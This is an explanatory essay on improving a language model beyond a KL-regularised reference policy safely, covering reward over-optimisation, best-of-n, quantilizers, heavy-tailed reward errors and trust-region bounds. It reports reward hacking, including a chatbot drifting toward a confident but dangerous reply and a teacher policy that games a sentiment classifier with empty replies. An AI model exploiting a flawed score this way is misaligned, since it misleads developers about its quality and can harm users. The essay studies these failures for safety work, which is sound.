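# Improving an AI policy beyond its reference policy in safe steps

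## The reference policy and the reasons for staying near it

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. A language model is a policy in which the situation is a user's request and the action is the response. Developers usually train the model first to predict the next word across a huge collection of writing (pretraining), and then to imitate good responses that people have written (supervised fine-tuning). After that they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

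The scoring system is never perfect, so in this last stage developers often penalise the model for departing from a version whose behaviour they already know. That version is called the reference policy, written π_ref, and is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The penalty limits the harm a flawed score can do, but also how much the model can improve. One way past this limit is to improve the model a little, check the result, make the improved model the new reference, and repeat. It is difficult to keep this process safe as the reference moves away from the model that developers first had reason to trust.

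### The score and what it stands for

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and the chatbot has three possible replies. Reply A gives the right figure in one sentence. Reply B gives the right figure and adds that the rice should go into the fridge soon after cooking. Reply C is long, friendly and confident, but its figure is far too high. The true reward is what people want from the reply, which here is advice that keeps them from getting ill. Training cannot measure that directly, so it maximises a proxy reward, a score that only approximates the true one.

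For language models, the proxy often comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons. People pick the better of two responses to the same request, and the network learns to give the chosen response a higher score. This process can introduce errors, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives length as an example. Raters often prefer detailed answers because terse ones leave out important qualifications. The reward model then learns to treat length as a sign of quality, and training against it produces answers that are longer than necessary. Such a reward model would give reply C a high score.

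Raters can contribute to the gap. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used 60,000 human comparisons to train a model to write summaries. Their labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and labellers can check for it quickly. The researchers concluded that the labellers had not been judging the quality the model was meant to learn.

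### The objective and its solution

The usual measure of how far a policy has moved is the KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler. For a single request, with π(y) as the probability that the trained policy gives response y,

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The fraction inside the logarithm is a response's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average of the log of this ratio over responses sampled from the trained policy. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero when the two policies are identical.

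If the reference chatbot gives reply A 70% of the time, B 29% and C 1%, then a policy that always gives B is log(1/0.29), or about 1.2 nats, away from it, and a policy that always gives C is about 4.6 nats away. The measure is not symmetric. If the average is taken over the reference's responses instead of the policy's, both policies are infinitely far away, because the reference sometimes gives replies that they never give. Cha and Cho (2025) note in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* that the first version is standard in large-scale training from human feedback. That version penalizes a policy heavily for giving responses the reference rarely gives, and much less for dropping ones the reference gives often.

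Training then looks for the policy that does best on

E_π[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where r is the proxy reward, E_π is the average over the policy's responses, and β is the penalty strength, a positive number that developers choose. The best policy has an exact form:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and most papers omit it and write "proportional to". Zhao proves the result with a Lagrange multiplier, but a rearrangement is enough. If we call the policy in the formula π*, substituting its definition into the objective gives β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest exactly when π equals π*.

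Each response starts with its reference probability, and training multiplies that probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. If one response scores β points more than another, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by about 2.7. A response with zero reference probability stays at zero whatever its score. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats this as a generalised form of Bayesian updating, with the reference as the prior and the score in place of evidence. The formula is the same whether the score comes from a reward model or an automatic check that an answer is correct.

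To see the effect of β, suppose replies A, B and C have proxy rewards of 1, 2 and 4, and true rewards of 1, 2 and −3.

| Policy | A | B | C | KL from reference (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0 | 1.32 | 1.25 |
| β = 4 | 64% | 34% | 2% | 0.01 | 1.40 | 1.26 |
| β = 1 | 41% | 47% | 12% | 0.30 | 1.82 | 0.99 |
| β = 0.5 | 10% | 31% | 59% | 2.21 | 3.07 | −1.03 |

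With β = 4 almost nothing changes. With β = 0.5 the chatbot gives the dangerous reply more often than not, yet its score is the highest in the table. This is over-optimisation, where the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. No value of β makes the chatbot give the best reply, B, even half the time, because loosening the penalty always favours C over B. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the point in general terms and calls the penalty a last-resort hedge, which limits how far a policy can move on a flawed score but does not correct the flaw.

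Developers have had other reasons for the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues wanted it to keep the policy's responses varied and within the range where the reward model's scores were still valid. In one of their tasks, labellers judged only the style of a passage, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, uses the penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model.

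Training only approximates the formula, since nobody can list every possible response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual arrangement, in which the reward model scores the finished response while the penalty applies at each token (a word or piece of a word). Ziegler and colleagues checked how close training comes to the optimum in a test task where they knew the reward function. After two million sampled passages, their policy was still well short of the optimum, and longer training closed most of the gap. They also found that runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, so the divergence has to be measured, and in some experiments they adjusted β during training to hold it at a chosen value.

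### Two kinds of closeness

Reinforcement learning also keeps policies close together for a quite different purpose, and the two are easy to mix up.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which became a standard algorithm for training from human feedback. In each round, PPO runs the current policy, records what happens, and uses the records to estimate how a slightly different policy would have done, weighting each action by how much more or less likely the new policy is to take it. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this works only when the two policies are close. The estimate and its slope match those of real performance when the policies are identical, but only approximately otherwise. The trust region is the set of policies close enough to the current one for estimates based on its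 records to remain reliable.

PPO discourages large moves by clipping. In the setting that worked best, once a good action has become 20% more likely than it was before the update, raising it further earns no more credit. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Training with no limit on the update averaged −0.39, and training with clipping averaged 0.82. (One task, a running "half cheetah", pulled the first figure below zero.)

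After each round, the new policy replaces the old one and the trust region moves with it, so a few hundred small updates can move a policy very far from where it began. This is not a problem for a simulated robot, because the experimenters trust the simulator's reward.

When developers train a policy from human feedback, the reward is a proxy, and they usually also keep the policy near a fixed model. Cha and Cho note that standard PPO keeps the policy near its previous version, while training from human feedback almost always keeps it near the initial fine-tuned model. A single run can do both. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) updated their summarising model with PPO and reduced each summary's score by β times the log ratio between the current policy and the original supervised model. The distance from the original model can be much larger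 than the distance moved in one update. In the robot experiments, the first PPO update on a hopping robot moved the policy about 0.02 nats, whereas Ziegler and colleagues let their policies end up 6 or 10 nats from the original model. This comparison is only rough, because the first figure is for single movements and the second is for passages of 24 tokens.

The terminology in the literature is inconsistent. Zhao calls the penalty for moving away from the reference a trust-region penalty, and *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) uses π_ref for the policy just before the update. *OR Else* (2026) distinguishes the frozen reference from the sampling policy, and adds that clipping alone does not strictly limit KL divergence.

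The distinction matters because one failure is harder to notice than the other. Developers notice an update that is too large for its measurements because performance tends to collapse. But when a policy has drifted too far from a trusted reference, the score may keep rising, and someone will find the problem only by examining the responses in another way.

### What "safe" means

A rising score is therefore poor evidence of safety, and safety needs its own definition. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) look for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected loss is at most α, a tolerance the user sets. The loss, which is separate from the reward, can be graded, or it can be 1 for an unacceptable response and 0 for any other. In the second case, the expected loss is the probability of an unacceptable response. Suppose reply C is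 unacceptable and α is 2%. The reference chatbot passes at 1%, and the policy with β = 4 passes narrowly at 1.9%. The policy with β = 1 fails at 12%, although it scores well above the reference.

Nobody knows these percentages exactly for a real model, and a test on a finite sample can mislead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds to α, which concerns the policy's behavior, a second number, δ, which accounts for the chance of unlucky data. It requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained policy has an expected harm below the tolerance. The method sets part of the data aside, trains a candidate policy on the rest, and uses the held-out part to compute an upper bound on the candidate's average harm. If the bound is too high, the method returns "No Solution Found", and the developer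 can go back to the base model.

This is stricter than requiring improvement. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) observes that a high-probability guarantee of a higher expected score is only one special case of a constraint on behaviour. But the stricter requirement still depends on a good measure of harm. Chittepu and colleagues train a cost model to score harm from human comparisons, just as one trains a reward model, and Zhao shows that comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same request. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, which is awkward for a method that compares harm with an absolute threshold. The bound covers harm only as the cost model scores it, and the cost model, like the reward model, is a proxy.

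### The problem and the proposed way out

If the reference policy meets the safety limit, staying close to it limits how far a new policy can exceed that limit. Prinster and colleagues cite an older result that the risk of a new policy is at most the risk of the reference plus an amount that grows with the divergence between them. A strong penalty keeps this divergence small, but Cha and Cho point out that it also blocks good behaviour that is rare in the reference. By the formula, a response that the reference gives one time in a million needs a score nearly 14β higher than the alternatives before it becomes as likely as all of them together. Training also learns from the policy's own samples, so it may never encounter such a response.

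A weak penalty lets the policy reach rare good responses, but it also lets the policy reach reply C. Some developers accept this risk. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that recent large training runs have succeeded with no explicit KL penalty, including one where fixed rules supplied the score. Accepting the risk seems reasonable when the score is hard to fool, but much less so when the score comes from a learned model of human approval.

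The third option is to keep the penalty and move the reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, k rounds of this with the same reward lead to the same policy as one round with β lowered to β/k. In its experiments, however, moving the reference gave a clearly higher true reward.

Developers start from a reference policy they trust, decide how far the next policy may depart from it, and train against the proxy reward within that limit. They test the result against the safety requirement, counting the risk that earlier rounds added. If it passes, it becomes the new reference, and if it fails, they keep the old one and either try a smaller step or stop. Before repeating these steps, they update the reward model on the new policy's responses. They may also use the new policy to help build a stronger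 overseer, meaning the person, model or combination of both that judges the policy in training.

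## What one fixed reference allows and what it guarantees

The simplest way to improve on a reference policy is best-of-n sampling, which needs no training. A developer draws n responses to the same request from the reference, scores them, and keeps the highest-scoring one. This amounts to a new policy whose behaviour is simple enough to calculate.

The rice chatbot gives reply A 70% of the time, B 29% and the dangerous reply C 1%, and the proxy reward ranks C first. Under best-of-n with n = 16, the new policy gives C whenever any of the sixteen draws is C, which happens 15% of the time. It gives A only if all sixteen draws are A, about 0.3% of the time, and B in the remaining 85%. Best-of-n gives B far more often than any KL penalty could, because it uses only the order of the scores and would choose C just as often if C scored 2.1 instead of 4.

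### The limit on improvement

To see how far best-of-n moves from the reference, suppose that no two responses tie, and let u be the share of the reference's responses that score below a given one. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below a given u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Best-of-n therefore produces a response at rank u more often than the reference does by a factor of n·u^(n−1). This factor is a density ratio, meaning how many times more likely one policy makes a response than another does, and here it never exceeds n. The average of its logarithm over the new policy's responses is the KL divergence:

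KL = log n − (n−1)/n

For n = 16, the formula gives 1.84 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that the formula is only an upper bound, although Stiennon and colleagues, among others, had used it as if it were exact. If a model has just two equally likely responses, the true divergence is at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the n draws are unlikely to include the same response twice, as is usual for long answers. The rice chatbot constantly repeats itself, so its true divergence at n = 16 is only about 1.29 nats. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended the bound to a wider class of rewards and models.

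How much a policy can improve at a given divergence from the reference depends on how often the reference produces exceptional responses. A reward has sub-Gaussian, or light, tails if extreme values are at least about as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Formally, log E_ref[exp(t(r − μ))] must be at most t²σ²/2 for every t, where r is the reward and μ is its average under the reference.

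The limit then follows from the KL-penalised objective, E_π[r] − β·KL, which no policy can raise above β·log Z. Measuring rewards from μ and applying the tail condition with t = 1/β gives, for any policy at divergence K,

gain ≤ βK + σ²/(2β)

This holds for every positive β, so we can choose the one that makes the right-hand side smallest, β = σ/√(2K). The result is

gain ≤ σ·√(2K)

| n | KL bound (nats) | Largest gain the KL bound allows | Actual gain for normally distributed scores |
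|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13σ | 1.03σ |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92σ | 1.77σ |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.52σ | 2.34σ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44σ | 3.24σ |

Best-of-n comes close to the limit, but its returns shrink quickly, with a thousand samples gaining less than twice as much as sixteen. Reinforcement learning avoids the repeated sampling but is subject to the same limit. For normally distributed scores, the ideal KL-penalised policy reaches the limit exactly, because multiplying a bell curve by an exponential shifts the curve without changing its width.

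Mroueh stresses that no algorithm can exceed this limit while the tails stay sub-Gaussian. The limit applies to the true reward as well as to the proxy, so a developer who wants responses six standard deviations better than the reference's average must let the policy diverge from the reference by at least 18 nats. If the reference produces exceptional responses more often, the limit rises, and for one class of fatter tails it gains an extra term proportional to K.

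### Over-optimisation, measured

A ceiling on both rewards does not ensure that they rise together. As n grows, the rice chatbot's average true reward rises from 1.25 to a peak of 1.59 at n = 6, then falls back to 1.25 by n = 16, while the proxy reward rises throughout.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this pattern in language models. Human judgements were too expensive for the purpose, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. They called its scores "gold" and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. On 90,000 of these pairs they trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed two simple curves:

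best-of-n: d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n curve, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b, so a policy at four times the peak's KL divergence has lost the entire gain. The researchers chose this curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and its predictions then held for up to 60,000.

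Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so divergence is a poor way to compare methods.

Gao and colleagues found that, at any given divergence, the gold score was the same with the KL penalty as without it. The penalty made the policy settle earlier, much as stopping training early would. They warned that this finding might depend heavily on their training settings, but it fits the formula for the optimal policy, in which β only sets how far the policy moves.

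These experiments used GPT-3 models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended this work to methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure, the same reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results well. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off but did not remove the decline.

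Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. Their theory gives each possible response an independent, normally distributed true reward. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses, and only a fraction p of them suit any particular request. Since the developer knows nothing about the others, the best available choice is the best of roughly 2pM responses. Together with the KL limit, this gives

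gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Raising the KL budget above log(1 + 2pM) does not help and may hurt. Once M is large, doubling the number of comparisons raises the useful budget by only 0.7 nats, and collecting 500 times as many raises it by about 6.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They applied the proxies to 128 new requests with 8,192 responses each and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could reach. This peak rose in line with the square root of log M, and the fit explained 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about equally well, so the evidence is strong for slow growth but weaker for the exact square root.

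Using the rule to set a budget requires care for three reasons. The theory treats responses as unrelated, but the proxies scored responses to requests they had never seen, so they must have generalised, and p only crudely allows for that. The experiments also selected or reweighted the reference's own responses instead of training a policy. Finally, the theory predicts that the true reward levels off, because it assumes a proxy that scores each response at its expected true reward given the data. Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall, which requires a proxy that is overconfident about some responses.

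*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves, in a related model, that the fall can be severe. Under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed, flawed objective tends to cause a catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. Under the same conditions, limiting the system's capability by the right amount produces valuable results. This supports the idea of an intermediate budget, but developers would still have to find it without being able to measure the true reward.

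### Quantilizers and a bound on unseen costs

Some harms may not affect the score. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a system tasked with making money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. The announcement introduces a paper by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the institute, that proposed a way to limit such harms without listing them.

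Taylor's quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people already trust, such as the trades human traders make. It ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from the best fraction q, as Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) sets out. With q = 1, the system imitates the trusted distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a system that always takes the highest-scoring action available.

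Suppose P(a) is the trusted probability of action a and Q(a) is the quantilizer's. Inside the best fraction, Q(a) equals P(a)/q. Outside it, Q(a) is zero, and an action on the boundary falls somewhere in between. So Q(a) is never more than P(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm an action does, and is never negative, we can multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions:

Σ_a Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ_a P(a)·c(a)

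The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. This bound holds even if nobody has written down c or thought of the harm it measures. If one human trade in a billion sets off a crash, a quantilizer with q = 1/16 sets one off at most sixteen times in a billion, however profitable a crash would be.

No policy with the same guarantee has a higher expected score than a quantilizer. The guarantee must hold even for a cost function that is nonzero for only one action, so the policy's density ratio can't exceed 1/q for any action. A quantilizer maximizes expected score under that cap by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows, then working downwards until the probabilities sum to 1.

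Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, since its density ratio never exceeds n. For normally distributed scores and a density ratio capped at 16, a quantilizer with q = 1/16 gains 1.97σ and best-of-16 gains 1.77σ. But best-of-16 is easier to run because it doesn't require estimating where the best sixteenth begins.

The bound assumes the harm from an action does not depend on how often the system takes it. One trader selling a stock does little harm, but a thousand copies of a system all selling it at once might do a great deal. The bound also covers only a single choice, and over a long series of choices the factors can multiply together.

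### Why a KL budget guarantees less

A KL budget guarantees less than a cap on the density ratio, because it limits only the average of the log ratio. Suppose a harmful act has probability one in a million under the reference. A density ratio of at most 16 keeps that probability to at most 16 in a million. To compare this with the guarantee from a KL budget alone, we can use a budget of 1.84 nats, the upper bound on the divergence of best-of-16.

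If the act has probability p under the reference and x under the new policy, the KL divergence is at least

x·log(x/p) + (1−x)·log((1−x)/(1−p))

and a policy can achieve this minimum by leaving everything else in proportion. With p at one in a million, the expression reaches 1.84 when x is about 16.5%. The budget alone therefore permits the harmful act about ten thousand times as often as the density-ratio cap does.

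Making the act rarer under the reference helps surprisingly little, because the permitted frequency depends on p only through its logarithm. At one in a trillion, the same budget would still permit the act 7.6% of the time. A larger budget permits it more often, and at 13.8 nats, the natural logarithm of a million, a policy may perform the one-in-a-million act every time. The limit on improvement means that any gain above about 5.3σ needs a budget at least that large.

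These figures are the worst that the budget permits, and a policy will reach them only if the harmful act scores much higher than the alternatives. The ideal KL-penalised policy is also safer when the score is bounded, because an unbounded score puts no cap on how much more likely a response can become. If scores lie between 0 and R, no response becomes more than exp(R/β) times as likely as under the reference policy. For scores between 0 and 1, this cap is about 16 when β = 0.36 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

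### Scores with heavy-tailed errors

KL divergence and density ratio differ most when the score is occasionally very wrong. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. They prove that if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a large value falls more slowly than any exponential, some policies can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

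The proof uses a policy that raises the probability of scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. These responses all score more than t, so they add at least about c to the average. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is roughly c/t times log(1/p), where p is the probability of scoring above t under the reference. In a heavy-tailed distribution, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises, while the gain in average score stays at about c or more.

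Suppose the reference's chance of a score above t is 1/t³. A policy that raises the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% has a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats from the reference, yet its average score is about 15 points, or 17 standard deviations, higher. If scores were normally distributed, a rise of 17 standard deviations would require about 150 nats. A density-ratio cap of 16 would limit the chance of a score above 1,000 to 16 in a billion.

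"Catastrophic" here means only that the developer sees an enormous improvement when there is almost none. If the true reward has light tails, a policy this close to the reference has almost the same average true reward as the reference. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome under an ordinary KL penalty would depend on the details of training. They think the failure is more likely when developers hold the divergence at a target value, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some experiments.

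They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. In one test they scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two open reward models, and in another they scored 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, but one of those for random tokens was ambiguous. The researchers then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the reference policy, and its average score would have risen by only a few hundredths of a point. The exploit would therefore have gained little with these reward models. But the models were small, the search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and the tests measured the tails of the score, so the tails of the error have to be inferred.

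Light-tailed errors are not enough for safety, however. Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the penalty raises the true reward indefinitely when the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is itself light-tailed with no upper limit. Gao and colleagues observed the opposite, probably because errors depend on the quality of the response. If a reward model scores excellent and terrible responses accurately but makes large errors on middling ones, the highest scores will go almost entirely to middling responses. Selecting harder for score then stops improving the true reward, even though no error has a heavy tail.

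A developer can rule out heavy tails by bounding the score. This does little harm when the score is only a rough guide, but it can create a new flaw. A stock-trading system with bounded rewards would have no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

### References that only imitate someone trusted

So far the reference has been the trusted policy itself. In practice, it is a model that has learned to imitate people the developers trust. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a KL penalty towards such an imitator may give little protection, even if the people it imitates would never misbehave.

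Part of the problem is that KL divergence is asymmetric. Training an imitator keeps KL(people‖imitator) small, which penalises it for failing to predict what people do but barely penalises it for giving some probability to things people never do. Suppose the imitator matches people except that it gives probability 0.1% to an action they never take. KL(people‖imitator) is then only about 0.001 nats. A new policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but KL(policy‖people) is infinite. Keeping KL(people‖imitator) and KL(policy‖imitator) small therefore does not guarantee that KL(policy‖people) is small.

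Cohen and colleagues then ask how much probability an ideal imitator must assign to bad behaviour. Their Bayesian imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrators behave, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and updates on what it sees. Each hypothesis has a rival that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. If stating the event and the new behaviour takes b extra bits of program, the rival starts with at least 2^(−b) of the original's weight. The two have made identical predictions so far, so past data cannot change their relative weight.

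When the event occurs, the imitator must therefore give the switch a probability of at least 2^(−b), and a trained policy can make the switch certain by adding about 0.7b nats to its KL divergence from the imitator. Twenty extra bits would add about 14 nats, the same as making a one-in-a-million act certain. The policy adds this divergence only once, however long it then continues. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that their number falls extraordinarily slowly.

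No real system performs this ideal reasoning, so the researchers tested the parts of the argument that they could. They used Mixtral, an open language model, as the reference policy. They trained a policy to play a teacher in conversation with a student, played by the unmodified Mixtral, and rewarded the teacher according to how positive a classifier judged the student's replies. The total KL budget was 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens.

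With 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns, after which empty replies were the natural continuation and added almost none. With 10 nats, the teacher gave empty replies less consistently. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model's conversations to those of the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and to those of the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

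A KL budget of 10 nats can make a behaviour certain only if the reference gives it a probability of at least about one in 22,000. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly respond to a student's remarks with silence, and concluded that the imitator was giving simple, unnatural behaviour more probability than people do. They also found that the effect did not weaken in longer conversations, so developers should watch the total KL divergence rather than the average per token.

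The experiment supports the claim that training can find and amplify simple behaviour that an imitator has failed to rule out. It does not show that reward-maximising behaviour is simple in general, which the theory requires, because silence happened to be both simple and well rewarded. The harm was also mild, since the teacher was only rude. Still, the mechanism requires only an imitator that is somewhat uncertain about unfamiliar situations, as every learned imitator is.

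A cap on the density ratio would have limited the damage. With a cap of 16, the teacher could have fallen into lasting silence at most sixteen times as often as the original imitator. But the cap would still have been relative to the imitator's habits, not those of real teachers.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns it. Where the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. If the set includes the correct hypothesis, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrators do. A KL limit relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as one relative to the demonstrators.

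This imitator becomes less likely to ask for help over time, but nobody yet knows how to build it at a practical scale. A group of separately trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend that where a catastrophe could happen, because all the models might overlook the same possibility.

### Trusted behaviour that includes harm

Even a perfect copy of human behaviour would include harmful actions, and a density-ratio cap lets a policy make them more likely, just as it does useful ones. The reference gives reply C 1% of the time. Because the proxy reward ranks that reply first, a quantilizer with q = 1/16 gives it 16% of the time, the full sixteenfold increase the cap allows. With q = 1/100, the chatbot always gives reply C.

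Carey spells out an assumption that would prevent this. People may forget some possible failures when they define a reward, but they should remember the mistakes they often make themselves. If so, the score penalises the common mistakes, and the trusted distribution keeps the others rare. Reply C breaks the assumption, because the reference gives it fairly often and the score rewards it. Carey also finds that quantilizing is worthwhile only when some fairly common actions are much better than average. Otherwise, plain imitation is better.

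A pretrained language model is a doubtful choice for the trusted distribution because it learned from frauds, villains in novels and stories about machines that deceive people, as well as from careful experts. If a developer asks it to continue a text as an outstanding biologist would, the result is usually sensible. But as the request implies more ability, fewer real people fit it, and the model becomes more likely to imitate something other than a real person. Selecting strictly for high scores has the same effect, since it favours responses that ordinary people rarely write.

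A safer reference therefore allows a larger cap. If the tolerance for harmful replies is 2% and the reference gives them 1% of the time, the cap can be no higher than 2. Best-of-2 satisfies this cap, but it gains only 0.56σ when scores are normally distributed. To use best-of-16 with the same guarantee, a developer would need a reference that gives harmful replies at most 0.125% of the time.

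## Choosing how far a single step may go

A developer who improves a policy in steps must decide how much the policy may change in each one. The limit in the previous section, on distance from a trusted reference, was needed because the reward might be wrong. Each step needs a limit even when the reward is perfect, because the developer's measurements come from the policy before the step and become less accurate as the policy changes.

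### Why measurements go out of date

Suppose the rice chatbot now answers in two sentences. The first gives a cautious limit of one day, and the second tells the user to chill the rice quickly. Giving a longer limit, which is correct for rice refrigerated from the start, would make the reply more useful and raise the true reward by 1. Dropping the second sentence would make the reply shorter and raise the true reward by 1, since the one-day limit leaves a safety margin. But if the chatbot makes both changes, some users will keep rice for days that was chilled too slowly, and the true reward will fall by 10.

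Suppose two changes to a policy each gain 1 alone but lose 10 together. A developer who has tested them only separately will expect a gain of 2 from making both. If a new policy makes each change independently with probability α, the predicted gain is 2α and the true gain is 2α − 12α². At α = 5%, the predicted gain is 0.10 and the true gain is 0.07. At α = 1/6 the true gain is zero, and at α = 1 it is a loss of 10. The error grows with the square of α because it arises only when both changes are made, which happens with probability α².

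The same thing happens in any task with several choices in a row. The advantage A_π(s, a) is the extra reward from taking action a in situation s and then following policy π, compared with following π throughout. The true gain of a new policy is the sum of its advantages over π in the situations that the new policy reaches. The developer has records only of the situations that π reached, so they predict the gain by adding up the advantages in those situations. *Safe Policy Iteration* notes that one policy's values predict another's performance well when the two lead to similar situations, as similar policies do.

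### The improvement bound

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how similar is similar enough. Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, finds a policy π′ that usually picks actions with large advantages, but follows it only a fraction α of the time:

π_new = (1 − α)·π + α·π′

They proved that the true gain is at least the predicted gain minus a penalty that grows roughly with α². The safe fraction can be tiny. Suppose a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, with γ = 0.99, which gives a horizon of about 100 steps. If the average advantage of π′ is a tenth of the largest possible reward, their rule allows following π′ only one time in 4,000. The guaranteed gain is then about 0.1% of the largest reward, with a policy's value measured as its average reward.

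Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result from mixtures to any two policies:

true gain ≥ predicted gain − 4εγα² / (1−γ)²

Both gains are in total discounted reward. ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any situation under the old policy. The total variation distance between the two policies in a situation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities, and α is now the largest such distance in any situation. If the two policies share random numbers so that they agree as often as possible, the distance in a situation is the probability that they choose different actions there.

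The proof runs the two policies side by side in this way:

1. A policy's average advantage over its own actions is zero. The new policy's average advantage in a situation therefore comes only from choices on which the two policies differ, and its size is at most 2αε.
2. The prediction for step t can be wrong only if the policies have already made different choices, which has probability at most tα. The average advantages in the two situations can then differ by up to 4αε. The expected error at step t is therefore at most 4εα²t.
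3. Weighting each step by γ^t and adding up gives the penalty, because the sum of t·γ^t over all steps is γ/(1−γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the penalty is 39,600α². A developer who will tolerate a loss of 0.1 from this error needs to keep α below about 0.0016, which means that in any situation the new policy may choose differently at most about once in 630 times. The predicted gain can't exceed 2αε/(1−γ), so the guaranteed gain can be at most ε/(4γ), or about 0.25, when α is about 0.0025. Above about α = 0.005, the bound guarantees no improvement.

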